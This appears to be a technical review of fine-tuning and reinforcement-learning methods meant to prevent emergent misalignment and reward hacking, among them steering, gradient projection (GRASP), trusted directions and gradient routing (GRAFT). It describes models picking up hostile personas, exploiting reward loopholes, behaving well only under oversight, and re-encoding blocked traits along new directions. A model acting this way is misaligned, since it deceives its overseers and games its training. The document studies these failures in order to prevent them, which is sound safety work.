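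Steering worked less well when the training data strongly induced the trait. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on data that raised sycophancy or hallucination scores to between 89% and 100%. Even with the strongest steering, hallucination scores were 70.0%, 77.3% and 94.6%. Sycophancy scores fell further in two of the models, to 27.9% in Llama-3.1-8B and 59.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. Tang and colleagues steered at one layer, while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them, which may explain part of the difference.

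Steering also changed how often the models complied with harmful requests, although it was not meant to. As Tang and colleagues strengthened the hallucination vector, the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened the model's refusals, and steering may have prevented some of that damage. With the sycophancy vector, the rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small rise is weak evidence, but the large fall shows that a persona direction can affect more than the trait it is named after.

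Steering acts on the activations, so it can work even when nobody can find the examples that teach the trait. Fel and colleagues trained OLMo-3-7B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This made the model more sycophantic, even though a judging model labelled under 1% of the answers sycophantic. Filtering the data reduced sycophancy only slightly. Preventative steering reduced it while keeping much of what else the model learned from the pairs, but a penalty on the model's use of the sycophancy direction worked better.

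### When ablation steers by accident

A commenter on the CAFT post, following a remark in *Persona Vectors*, pointed out that ablation might sometimes work as preventative steering. Zero has no special meaning in the residual stream, so setting a component to zero can move the activations in either direction. Suppose v points toward misalignment and the activations average −2 along it. Removing the component then moves them toward misalignment, on average by as much as adding 2v would. If they average +2, removing it moves them away from misalignment.

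The commenter predicted that ablation moved the activations toward misalignment in model A but not in model B, and Casademunt's results fit this. Instead of ablating, Casademunt steered during training with the average component of the training data's activations along the CAFT directions. Adding the negative of that average reduced misalignment in model A, while adding the average itself reduced it in model B. Ablation shifts activations by the negative of their average, so it moved model A's activations in the direction that reduced misalignment and model B's in the opposite direction.

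The test assumes that steering which helps during training points toward misalignment. Casademunt did not check this directly by steering the finished models, but *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports an experiment that supports it. Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from a misalignment direction during fine-tuning, and misaligned answers rose from 24% to 51%, apparently because training had to compensate for the steering. They ran each condition only once.

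Accidental steering probably doesn't explain the whole effect, even in model A. With a constant vector, Casademunt had to multiply the average by about three to five to get close to CAFT's full effect. Detached projection nearly matched CAFT while shifting the activations by only one times the average. Unlike a constant vector, it also removes the differences between tokens along the direction and stops later layers from learning to read that direction. Either of these could account for the rest of the effect.

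The difference between removing a component and adding a constant matters most for misleading cues. If a cue is +1 in some examples and −1 in others, adding 5 makes the values 6 and 4, which a later layer can still tell apart. Ablation sets both to 0. Casademunt therefore suggests CAFT when a model should not use information along a direction at all, and thinks steering may suit emergent misalignment better.

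### Two conjectures about why gradient removal failed

Casademunt offers two possible reasons why gradient projection failed in model A. Later layers could have learned to respond more strongly to the blocked directions, as c did in the toy model, or training could have used other misaligned directions. Casademunt's experiments did not measure whether either happened. In model B, perhaps no other misaligned direction was easy enough to learn, so the narrow coding habit became easier to learn than broad misalignment.

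Blocking the gradient also failed in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, which fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on harmful advice and tried two ways of blocking the model's persona directions. Subtracting these directions from the activations throughout training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while subtracting the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. Projecting the persona directions out of the weight gradient had no effect, with 26.6% of answers misaligned compared with 26.7% without the projection.

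These numbers are hard to compare directly because the activation runs trained seven kinds of weight matrix in each layer, while the gradient runs trained only the two kinds that write to the residual stream. The activation block also reduced the model's score for giving the harmful advice it was trained on from 0.902 to zero, whereas the score under the gradient block was 0.819. The activation block may therefore have stopped the model from learning to play a reckless adviser at all, instead of separating the narrow behaviour from the broad one.

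The gradient block in this test was also weaker than Casademunt's, because it restricted only what each matrix could learn to write directly. Suppose a neuron in layer 15 already responds to another direction, q, by writing the persona direction. The block still lets training teach layer 10 to write more along q, which makes the neuron write more of the persona direction. Casademunt's version, applied to the residual stream after layer 15, removes the gradient that would teach layer 10 to do this. It does the same for every other earlier route into the persona direction at that point.

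In another run, the researcher kept only the part of the weight gradient along the persona directions, and the model gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time. Training can therefore produce some misalignment through these directions alone. But blocking this part of the gradient did not prevent misalignment, which shows that training does not need to change the weights along these directions to produce it.

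Evidence from a related method counts against later layers as the sole explanation. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) penalizes changes in selected internal features linked to misalignment during fine-tuning, but misalignment returns when training continues for longer. In a model where it had returned, Ustaomeroglu and Qu intervened on the activations at or before the blocked layer and left the later layers as trained. The misalignment disappeared, so the changes in later layers were not enough to produce it. Blocking more features also suppressed more of the returning misalignment, which fits Casademunt's second conjecture better. Runjin Chen and colleagues had a similar failure when they penalized a trait's direction and training encoded the trait along other directions. But both methods used penalties, and unlike gradient projection, a penalty discourages later layers from using a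 direction, so the first conjecture could still be right for model A.

### What each block leaves open

In the toy model, the two methods differ in whether the later layer can still learn the behaviour. Suppose the network has no separate circuit for the behaviour and no legitimate skill, and the early layer's strength a is frozen at 0.1. Under gradient projection, the later layer's strength c can still grow. Halving the initial error takes about 690 steps, compared with 6 without a block, but c eventually reaches 10 and s reaches 1. Under CAFT, the later layer receives nothing along the direction, so neither a nor c has a gradient, and s is still 0.1 in the finished model, however long training lasted.

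CAFT also fails if we restore the separate circuit. The circuit's weight grows until the circuit produces the behaviour on its own, and s is 1.1 once the subtraction ends. Halving the error takes about 173 steps, compared with 139 under gradient projection, so blocking the route through the later layer helps little when another route is already faster.

A pretrained network can also carry a concept past an activation block in nonlinear form, as the small residual network did earlier. Fel and colleagues trained DINOv2, an image model, to tell land birds from water birds using pictures whose background always matched the type of bird. At layer 9 they erased the background with LEACE and let every layer keep training. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a new linear probe at that layer scored only 0.59 at detecting the background, but a nonlinear probe scored above 0.98. Within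 two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, so the later layers could still use it to classify the birds.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prefer gradient projection for fine-tuning because it lets the network keep using directions it already uses. However, the developer must identify the directions that training would otherwise change. Casademunt points out that preventative steering may not require this. If several directions can make a model misaligned, adding any one of them may be enough to produce the misaligned persona that fits the data, even if fine-tuning would have used a different one. Steering blocks none of these directions but aims to remove the training pressure to use them, so its effectiveness depends on how closely the added vector matches the behaviour that the data would train.

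## Behaviours the data merely carries and behaviours it rewards

In the toy model, freezing one weight failed completely when the unwanted behaviour was the only way to lower the loss, but worked well when the network could learn a legitimate skill instead. If real networks are similar, a developer could predict whether gradient projection will keep suppressing a behaviour by checking whether the training loss can fall without it. The hostile persona that comes with training on insecure code is a good test case because the coding task does not seem to require it. Another is exploiting a loophole in mathematics problems, which earns more reward than solving them honestly.

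### Comparing the lowest loss with and without the behaviour

An incidental behaviour comes along with the training data, but the network can reach a low loss without it. A rewarded behaviour itself lowers the loss or raises the reward, so training keeps reinforcing it. We can make this distinction exact by comparing the lowest training loss the network can reach with the lowest it can reach without learning the behaviour. The gap is zero for an incidental behaviour and positive for a rewarded one. In the toy model, keeping s at its starting value of 0.1 left a loss of 0.405 when there was no legitimate skill to learn, and no loss when there was one.

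Training can still produce the behaviour when the gap is zero. The toy network raised s to 0.6 even with the legitimate skill available and nothing blocked. Projection only has to slow the behaviour down until the skill has removed the error.

If a behaviour is incidental, projection should keep working in long runs, and the protected model should reach about the same training loss as an unprotected one. If the behaviour is rewarded, either it should eventually return or the loss should stay higher. Developers can't calculate the gap in loss for a language model, but they can estimate it by training with and without projection and comparing the final losses.

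Training can reward a behaviour on some prompts and not on others. A malicious persona may well help a model predict insecure replies to coding requests, and if so, training rewards the persona on those requests. But the data contain no questions about history, so the loss is the same whether or not the model answers those with hostility.

### How GRASP chooses what to remove

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues call their method GRASP, short for gradient projection of associated spurious patterns. It first fine-tunes a model without protection, then starts again, this time blocking the strongest pair of directions from each weight change in the first run. The developer doesn't have to label the unwanted behaviour or know what it is.

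To find the pairs, GRASP uses singular value decomposition, which writes the total change in a matrix as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern makes the layer write along one output direction, u, in response to one input direction, v. The singular values σ give the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. GRASP keeps only u₁ and v₁. During retraining, it replaces the matrix's gradient g with

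g′ = g − (u₁ᵀgv₁)u₁v₁ᵀ

In the 32-billion-parameter coding model, training adjusts seven matrices in each of 64 layers, so GRASP blocks 448 patterns. The subtraction needs little computation, but the developer has to fine-tune the model twice.

The method relies on the unwanted behaviour pushing the weights the same way on every example, while the task pushes them in many different ways. Suppose 100 examples each push with strength 1 along the persona's pattern. Each also pushes with strength 2 along one of 25 task patterns, with four examples per pattern. If all the patterns are perpendicular, the persona's pattern reaches a total strength of 100 and each task pattern reaches only 8, even though the task's push was stronger in every example.

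### The assumptions behind the two theorems

The theorems rest on three assumptions about the persona part and the task part of each example's gradient. The first is that the persona part has the form αuvᵀ, where u and v are fixed and only the strength α varies, staying positive with an average of ᾱ. The second is that the task parts vary randomly around an average, μ, which spreads about equally over r patterns, so that none is stronger than ‖μ‖/√r, where ‖μ‖ is the overall size of μ. The third, "spurious means surprising", is that ᾱ is much larger than both ‖μ‖ and the random variation left after averaging over all N examples.

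The first theorem then guarantees that GRASP's pair is close to the persona's true pair:

|u₁·u| × |v₁·v| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ᾱ√r) − a term that shrinks as 1/√N

In the example, ᾱ is 1, r is 25 and ‖μ‖ is 0.4. If we leave out the last term, the product of the two cosine similarities is at least 0.84. The proof bounds σ₁ from below by the component of ΔW along the persona's true pair. When every task pattern is weak, only a pair close to the true one can have a component that large.

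According to the second theorem, blocking the pair removes nearly all of the persona's part of any later gradient, but at most about 1/√r of the average task gradient, which would be a fifth in the example.

The first assumption fixes the persona's gradient along one pair per matrix throughout training. This excludes rerouting, where the network learns the persona through a different pair once that one is blocked, so the theorems don't prove that rerouting can't happen. Only experiments can show whether it does.

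The argument for the third assumption also gives a reason to doubt that the persona is incidental. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat the loss as the sum of two terms, one for predicting the task and one for predicting the persona given the task. They argue that a pretrained model can already write some code but doesn't predict a malicious author for every piece of code, so the second term produces the larger gradient. If so, learning to predict the persona lowers the training loss on coding requests, and only the persona's spread to other subjects would be incidental.

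They support the assumption with the educational control, in which the same code with a harmless purpose caused little misalignment. That result doesn't hold in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version.

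### GRASP on insecure code

The main experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the 6,000 insecure-code examples. The researchers collected 100 answers to each of eight general questions and counted misaligned answers in two ways. The strict count leaves out incoherent answers. The loose count includes every answer with a low alignment score, probably including a good deal of code and nonsense. They also measured how often the model wrote vulnerable code on 1,000 new coding prompts. The "labelled direction" rows use a different method to find what to remove.

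| Training | Misaligned, strict count | Misaligned, loose count | Vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9% |
| Labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8% |
| Labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 2 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3% |

After three epochs (passes through the training data), the GRASP model had learned 97% of what the unprotected model learned about writing vulnerable code, measured from the original model's baseline of 39.9%. None of its 800 answers were misaligned. That result is compatible with a true misalignment rate of up to about 0.4%, so the reduction is at least roughly tenfold on the strict count.

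The coding score rose between the second and third epochs, but the misalignment did not return, as we would expect for an incidental behaviour. The blocked patterns probably contained some of the coding task too, which would explain why the score was lower after two epochs. The model could then relearn that part through other patterns because doing so still reduced the loss, while giving hostile answers to general questions brought no comparable reduction.

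Comparing training losses would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't report them. The eight questions also don't test whether the model stayed well-behaved in conversations that resemble its training data. The GPT-4.1 models trained on educational code did not stay well-behaved in such conversations.

### GRASP on medical advice and political slant

In the second experiment, the researchers trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for one epoch on 7,049 conversations in which an assistant gives subtly wrong medical advice in a friendly, confident tone. GRASP reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.5%, or from about 22 answers to 4. They also scored how closely the model's medical answers followed the instructions used to write the training data, on a scale from 0 to 5. The average was 2.28 with or without GRASP, so the model still learned to give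 the bad advice.

Removing the same kind of direction from the activations only at inference reduced misalignment slightly further, to 0.3%. But the medical score fell to 1.18, and the model refused to answer 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 under GRASP.

The researchers used this medical model to check that the block had worked in the weights. For each of its 196 trained matrices, they measured what share of the length of the weight change lay along the blocked pattern. The average was 0.718 without protection and 0.015 with GRASP, a roughly 49-fold reduction. With GRASP, no matrix exceeded 0.061. They measured only the blocked patterns, so training may or may not have encoded the persona along others.

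For the third experiment, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues built a dataset of 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% of them right-leaning and the rest neutral. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on it and had GPT-4o judge the political slant of 600 continuations on subjects such as immigration and gun control. The right-leaning score was 0.336 before training, 0.473 after ordinary training and 0.397 with GRASP, so GRASP reduced the rightward drift from 0.137 to 0.061.

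The model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 without it. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues see this as a sign that GRASP removed the slant and left the task intact. But the original model scored 1.69, so fine-tuning made the advice worse in both cases. GRASP moved the model back toward its starting point on both measures, and training it less might have done the same. A better test would measure how well each model predicts new Reddit posts.

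In the three experiments, the share of the unwanted change that survived GRASP was zero for insecure code, about a fifth for medical advice and 45% for political slant. Differences in the training data could explain this order. Code contains few opinions about people or history, whereas the medical answers are themselves harmful and most of the Reddit posts are slanted, so predicting them probably rewards the behaviour more. This is only a hint, because the experiments also differ in model size, training length and scoring.

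### Why the labelled direction failed

The version of the method with a labelled direction seemed to work at first. After one epoch, 1.0% of answers were misaligned on the loose count and 0.6% on the strict count. After two epochs, the figures were 9.8% and 3.3%. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finding new directions in which to encode the persona. If so, the persona was not merely incidental, since the model went on to learn it despite the block.

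The two versions differed in more than the use of labels. To get the labelled direction, the researchers had a judging model sort the unprotected model's answers into misaligned and aligned, then took the difference between the two groups' average activations. That difference shows how the finished model represents misalignment. GRASP's patterns come from the weight changes, so they show what training altered to produce misalignment. The representation and the alteration can be quite different. For example, training might strengthen an early neuron that detects coding requests, and existing connections might turn its output into the persona's direction several layers later.

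The methods probably also differed in how many matrices they covered. GRASP fits a separate pattern to each of the 448 matrices. A direction taken from the residual stream applies most naturally to the matrices that write to the stream, which are two of the seven in each layer. If the direction is blocked only in those two, training can still change the other five and so change the inputs to those two.

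The low rate after one epoch may also have had little to do with the projection. By then, the model's gain in writing vulnerable code was 72% of the unprotected model's. In the runs that Schreiber and Goldstein studied, the model had learned 75% to 100% of the coding skill by the last safe checkpoint. An unprotected model might therefore also have looked safe after one epoch, but the paper gives no result for one. After two epochs, the strict count was 3.3% with the labelled direction and 4.0% without protection, a difference small enough to be chance. The loose count was 9.8% with the labelled direction and 59.1% without protection, so the projection did have some effect. But it may never have blocked most of the coherent misalignment, in which case there was no rerouting to explain.

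Gilligan-Lee and colleagues inferred the new directions from the behaviour, without looking for them inside the model. *BLOCK-EM* shows how to look for them there. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to give bad financial advice, a strong penalty on 20 features at layer 20 reduced broad misalignment from 40% to 2.8% after one epoch. The misalignment returned in later epochs, even when they froze every layer above layer 20. They then repeated their original search on the misaligned model and found new features at layer 20 that could control the behaviour. These features are much better evidence of new directions than a rising misalignment rate alone.

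### Taking the direction from the weights is not always enough

If the labelled direction failed only because it came from activations, directions taken from weight changes should work well in other experiments. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* tested such directions on harmful financial advice, after projecting out persona directions derived from activations had made no difference. The researcher took three models already fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and extracted the eight output directions that their weight changes had most in common.

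Blocking these weight-derived directions in a new fine-tune reduced misaligned answers only from 22.6% to 20.9%. A more sensitive measure, the model's relative preference for misaligned answers, fell by 0.54, compared with 0.15 when the researcher blocked eight random directions. Weight-derived directions worked slightly better than activation-derived ones, but much less well than GRASP.

The block kept almost all of the update out of the eight directions. They held 17.1% of the squared length of the trained LoRA output factors without the block and 0.08% with it. But 83% of the ordinary update already lay outside these directions, so training could produce most of the misalignment there without finding a new route. GRASP's single pattern per matrix contained far more of the update, about 60% of its squared size in the medical model. This may be why GRASP worked better, although the two studies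 used different models and data.

GRASP also fits its patterns to the dataset it later trains on, while the eight directions were a compromise between three datasets and were applied identically to every layer. Misalignment directions can vary a lot between datasets, so GRASP's more specific patterns are probably safer.

In Casademunt's experiment, Qwen and Mistral were both fine-tuned on insecure code, but gradient projection prevented most of the misalignment in one model and failed in the other. So the data alone doesn't determine whether projection works. How fast the network learns the task and the behaviour through the remaining parameters also depends on the model and the chosen directions.

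### Keeping only trusted directions

When training rewards a behaviour, finishing the task doesn't remove the pressure to learn that behaviour. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent reward hacking by keeping only a few approved directions of the gradient. They describe their workshop paper as a preliminary study.

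Their method, trusted-direction projection, first trains the model for a small number of supervised steps on clean data. Singular value decomposition of the resulting weight changes gives K output directions, which form the columns of U, and their singular values. In reinforcement learning, each matrix's gradient G then becomes

G′ = UΛUᵀG

Λ multiplies the component along each trusted direction by that direction's singular value divided by the sum of the K singular values. Suppose K is 2 and the clean training gave singular values of 3 and 1, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a column of the gradient has a component of 4 along each trusted direction and 10 outside them, the method scales the two 4s to 3 and 1 and discards the 10.

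GRASP does nearly the reverse, deleting the strongest pattern and keeping everything else. Both approaches can make sense, because Deng and colleagues take their patterns from data without the loophole, while GRASP takes them from data that carry the unwanted behaviour. But Deng and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the strongest pattern in reinforcement learning accounts for much of the gain in performance. Applying GRASP to such a run might mostly remove what the model would learn about the task.

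The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 24,379 mathematics problems whose prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the reward without solving the problem. They tracked this reward and the true reward, measured on problems without the loophole. With ordinary training, the reward on prompts with the loophole rose to about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps as the model learned to exploit it. With five or ten trusted directions, the model did not exploit the loophole until about step 200. With one, it had not reached that stage when the experiment ended at step 400.

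| Training | Highest true reward | After 1 epoch | After 2 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.000 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.000 |
| 1 trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| 5 trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| 10 trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The last column probably stops just before the models with five and ten directions began to hack, which makes them look as durable as the model with one. Training used eight GPUs, with four items on each and 64 rounds of accumulation, for 2,048 items per step. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. If the items are answers, each step covered 256 problems and two epochs took about 190 steps. The models with five and ten directions began to hack roughly ten steps later. If the items are problems, two epochs took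 only 24 steps. The ordinary model's true reward would then have fallen to zero well before its hacking levelled off at around step 50, which seems less likely.

These results fit the prediction that projection delays a rewarded behaviour. The loophole gave a reward of about 0.9, while the best true reward was 0.541. Solving problems honestly could never remove the incentive to hack, because only the loophole gave any reward on problems the model couldn't solve. The model still learned to hack even though keeping only ten trusted directions in a matrix with 2,048 outputs blocks more than 99% of the output directions.

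The model could still learn to hack because the method restricts what each matrix learns to write but not what it responds to. A layer could learn to detect the loophole in the prompt and signal it to later layers along a trusted direction. More trusted directions give training more ways to do this, which may be why five and ten failed sooner than one. It is unclear whether using one direction prevents hacking or only delays it beyond step 400.

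Some of the delay could also come from generally slower learning. The weights in Λ add up to 1, so with ten equally strong directions, each keeps only a tenth of its gradient. Adam would largely cancel an overall reduction like this, but plain gradient descent would not. A run with random directions would show how much of the benefit came from the clean data, but Deng and colleagues don't report one. Their table of true rewards also leaves out the model before training, so it doesn't show how much mathematics the protected models learned.

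Deng and colleagues chose the method after comparing a clean run with a hacking run. They measured how similar the strongest output direction was at steps 20 and 80. The similarity averaged around 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 less in the hacking run, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers. They argue that reward hacking happens when training drifts away from a stable direction. The comparison doesn't establish whether the drift causes the hacking, because the ordinary model learned to hack between those two steps, and learning any new behaviour could change the direction.

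Gradient regularization, one of the methods in the table, penalizes the squared length of the gradient and doesn't use directions. The penalty favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that reward hacks often depend on narrow errors in the scoring. The penalty prevented hacking in their experiment where a small model otherwise learned to fool a judge on school mathematics problems, but they do not show that it keeps training away from wrong solutions that are stable. A loophole that works on every problem might be such a solution, which could explain why the penalty only delayed hacking in the comparison by Deng and colleagues.

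### When the harmful style helps predict the text

Many datasets fall between the two cases. In the medical data, the model is trained to predict bad advice. Suppose an answer has 200 tokens and one of them determines whether the advice is safe. A model that predicts good advice might give the harmful token a probability of 0.1, and one that predicts bad advice might give it 0.8. The difference in loss is 2.08 on that token, but only 0.01 when averaged over the answer. Learning to predict bad advice therefore lowers the loss, but the effect is easy to miss in the average.

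The model can get this benefit either by becoming reckless in general or by learning to be wrong only about medicine. If both lower the loss equally well, broad misalignment is still incidental. But the narrow solution may be harder to learn. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2026 that the general solution was more efficient and more stable.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for signs that ordinary training could reach the narrow solution. Across several models and datasets, broad misalignment mostly increased as the training loss fell. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate, to look for a run that was better aligned than another despite an equal or lower loss. The differences they found were small and shrank as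 they collected more answers.

This could mean that lowering the loss requires broad misalignment, but the experiment can't establish that. None of the schedules favoured the narrow solution, so all the runs may have followed the easier path. *BLOCK-EM* shows that a model can get close to the same loss with much less misalignment. Averaged over six datasets, its penalty reduced broad misalignment by 93% and the intended bad behaviour by only 4%, while the training loss rose modestly in the financial runs. Misalignment returned in later epochs, which suggests that some pressure towards it remained, perhaps because the general solution still lowered the loss slightly further or was easier to reach.

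A block can also be so complete that the network learns neither solution. For example, the activation block in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* kept misalignment at 0.02% even after a second epoch.

A developer can check whether a finished projection run is still holding back a rewarded behaviour by computing the ordinary, unprojected gradient on the training data and measuring whether a small step would strengthen the behaviour. If it would, the pressure remains, and with longer training the network may learn the behaviour despite the projection. The result needs comparison with a step on harmless data, because even ordinary chat data pushed Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct slightly toward misaligned answers. The developer can also switch off the projection and train for a few hundred more steps. In the toy model with a legitimate skill, this changes nothing because no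 error remains, but without the skill the behaviour returns almost immediately.

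## Sending the gradient to parameters that are later deleted

When training rewards a behaviour, gradient projection leaves an error that the network can correct by learning the behaviour in other parameters. Another approach lets the network learn the behaviour, but only in parameters that the developer deletes after training. The behaviour then lowers the loss as usual, so less error remains to train it into other parameters. The developer has to label some examples of the behaviour, by hand or with a monitor, but doesn't have to know how the network represents it.

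### Masking by example instead of by direction

When an example is labelled as showing the unwanted behaviour, masking freezes the parameters that will be kept, so only the removable ones learn from it. All other examples train both sets. Freezing parameters is a simple case of gradient projection, but the projections in earlier sections mostly remove a direction from every example, and they fail if that direction is wrong. With masking, the developer chooses which parameters should learn the behaviour before the network has learned anything.

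A second toy model shows the effect of unlabelled examples. The kept part produces the behaviour with strength r and the removable part with strength f, both starting at 0.01. The loss is ½(1 − r − f)², so it rewards the behaviour. Half of the examples are labelled and train only f, while the unlabelled half train both. f therefore grows at a rate equal to the remaining error, 1 − r − f, and r grows at half that rate. Training ends with r at about 0.34, and this much of the behaviour remains after the developer deletes f.

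The developer could instead have discarded the labelled examples and trained a network with no removable part. The unlabelled half would then have pushed r to 1, because nothing else would have corrected the error. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues similarly that training does not push a model to store dangerous facts from pretraining data elsewhere if it can already draw on them in the removable part.

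### Gradient routing and absorption

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the general method. The network computes its output as usual, but each example has a mask that controls where its gradient can flow. At a masked layer, the activation h becomes

m × h + (1 − m) × stop(h)

where stop() keeps the value of h but lets no gradient through. The two terms always add up to h, so the mask m doesn't affect the output. With m = 1 the gradient passes through h normally, and with m = 0 it stops there.

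To remove a capability, the method first adds extra neurons to some layers. During training, it routes the unwanted examples to these neurons by lowering the original neurons' learning rate on those examples, sometimes below zero. Finally, it deletes the extra neurons and briefly fine-tunes the network on other data to repair the damage.

They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, trying to remove what it learned from any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When they labelled all of these stories, a model trained from scratch without them resisted relearning best. When they labelled only some, routing removed more than discarding the labelled stories did, even after they retrained each model on 64 forest stories. But routing also made the model worse at other stories, and the more data they routed, the worse it got.

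Labelling a few words was enough to capture a wider topic. In another model, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream. After training, the words most closely aligned with that entry also included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, though they had not routed any of these.

In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they sent the gradients from 20 words, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons at first raised the loss more on ordinary web text (by 1.94) than on texts about hazardous biology (by 1.69). They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and retrained it on two of the biology texts. After this, the loss was 0.18 above its original value on biology and only 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on biology was still 0.17 when they left the 20 words out of the measurement,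 so the deletion had affected more than those words.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that routing a few examples creates features in the removable part that are also useful on related, unlabelled examples. Because that part stays active on all the data, its features reduce the error on the unlabelled examples too, so the network doesn't learn them elsewhere. A comparison supports this explanation. Another modular method, which kept a separate module active only for labelled examples, failed to remove the capability unless every example had a label.

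The removable part's features may also grow faster once they exist. Suppose r and f are each the product of a writing weight and a reading weight, and all four weights start at 0.1. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight in its product, so the stronger part learns more from the same unlabelled example. With half the examples labelled, r ends at 0.095 instead of 0.34.

### How many labels pretraining needs

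In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested how well routing tolerates missing labels. Their version, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for deletion, and treats three groups of examples differently.

| Examples | Removable parameters | Kept parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Active, learning | Active, not learning |
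| Unlabelled | Active, learning | Active, learning |
| Labelled as safe | Switched off | Active, learning |

Cloud and colleagues masked activations. This stops the gradient from passing through the masked neurons to earlier layers, and it doesn't protect the weights that carry the neurons' output back to the residual stream. Selective Gradient Masking avoids both problems by computing the whole gradient first and then setting the entries for kept parameters to zero.

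In the first test, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. To measure leakage, they found how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to train on to predict Spanish equally well, and divided that by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, an ordinary model would need 965,000 tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, but the largest tested had only 64 million parameters.

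These figures may be too low. Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but not when they measured leakage.

They also looked for absorption directly, by switching off the masks in a trained model and measuring the gradients. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the removable parameters than English text, as absorption predicts. But in the kept parameters, the two languages produced gradients of similar size, so gradient size alone can't explain why so little Spanish leaked. This model was trained with every Spanish story labelled, so the test shows where an already separated model would store new Spanish, but not how the separation develops when labels are missing.

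The second test removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. When Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned it on biology, it took 350 steps to catch up with an unfiltered model, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had learned biology and then gone through RMU, a method for removing knowledge after training, caught up in 50 steps. Some of the removal was superficial, though. The routed model at first relearned biology faster than a model of equal general ability trained without the biology articles, then slowed to the same pace. Routing also wasted about 5% of the training compute spent on general knowledge.

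Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave a model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored each model by the share of ordinary training that would produce the same loss, so a lower score on a deleted subject is better. With half of the labels missing, routing scored 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for discarding the labelled data. With complete labels, the two methods performed equally well in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They suggest that absorption explains the difference but did not test this.

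### GRAFT: routing reward hacks into an adapter

Missing labels are a harder problem in reinforcement learning, where the model can learn to behave badly only when nobody checks. Cloud and colleagues showed this in a small grid game with one square the agent should reach and one it should avoid. The agent could see which squares were under oversight, and ordinary training taught it to avoid the bad square only when that square was under oversight. With labels at 5% oversight, routing worked about as well as other methods did with six times as much oversight.

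Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the idea to reward hacking in language models. They assume a monitor that catches some kinds of hack and always misses others. If a developer lowers the reward of flagged answers, the hacks the monitor misses become the easiest way to earn reward. Their method, GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning), uses the monitor only to decide which parameters each answer updates, and leaves the reward unchanged.

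GRAFT freezes the pretrained model and adds two small adapters to the MLP in every layer, whose output becomes

MLP(x) + R(x) + F(x)

The retain adapter, R, stays in the finished model, and the developer deletes the forget adapter, F, after training. In an 8-billion-parameter model, each adapter has 64 neurons per layer. Both adapters' output weights start at zero, so neither adapter has any effect at first.

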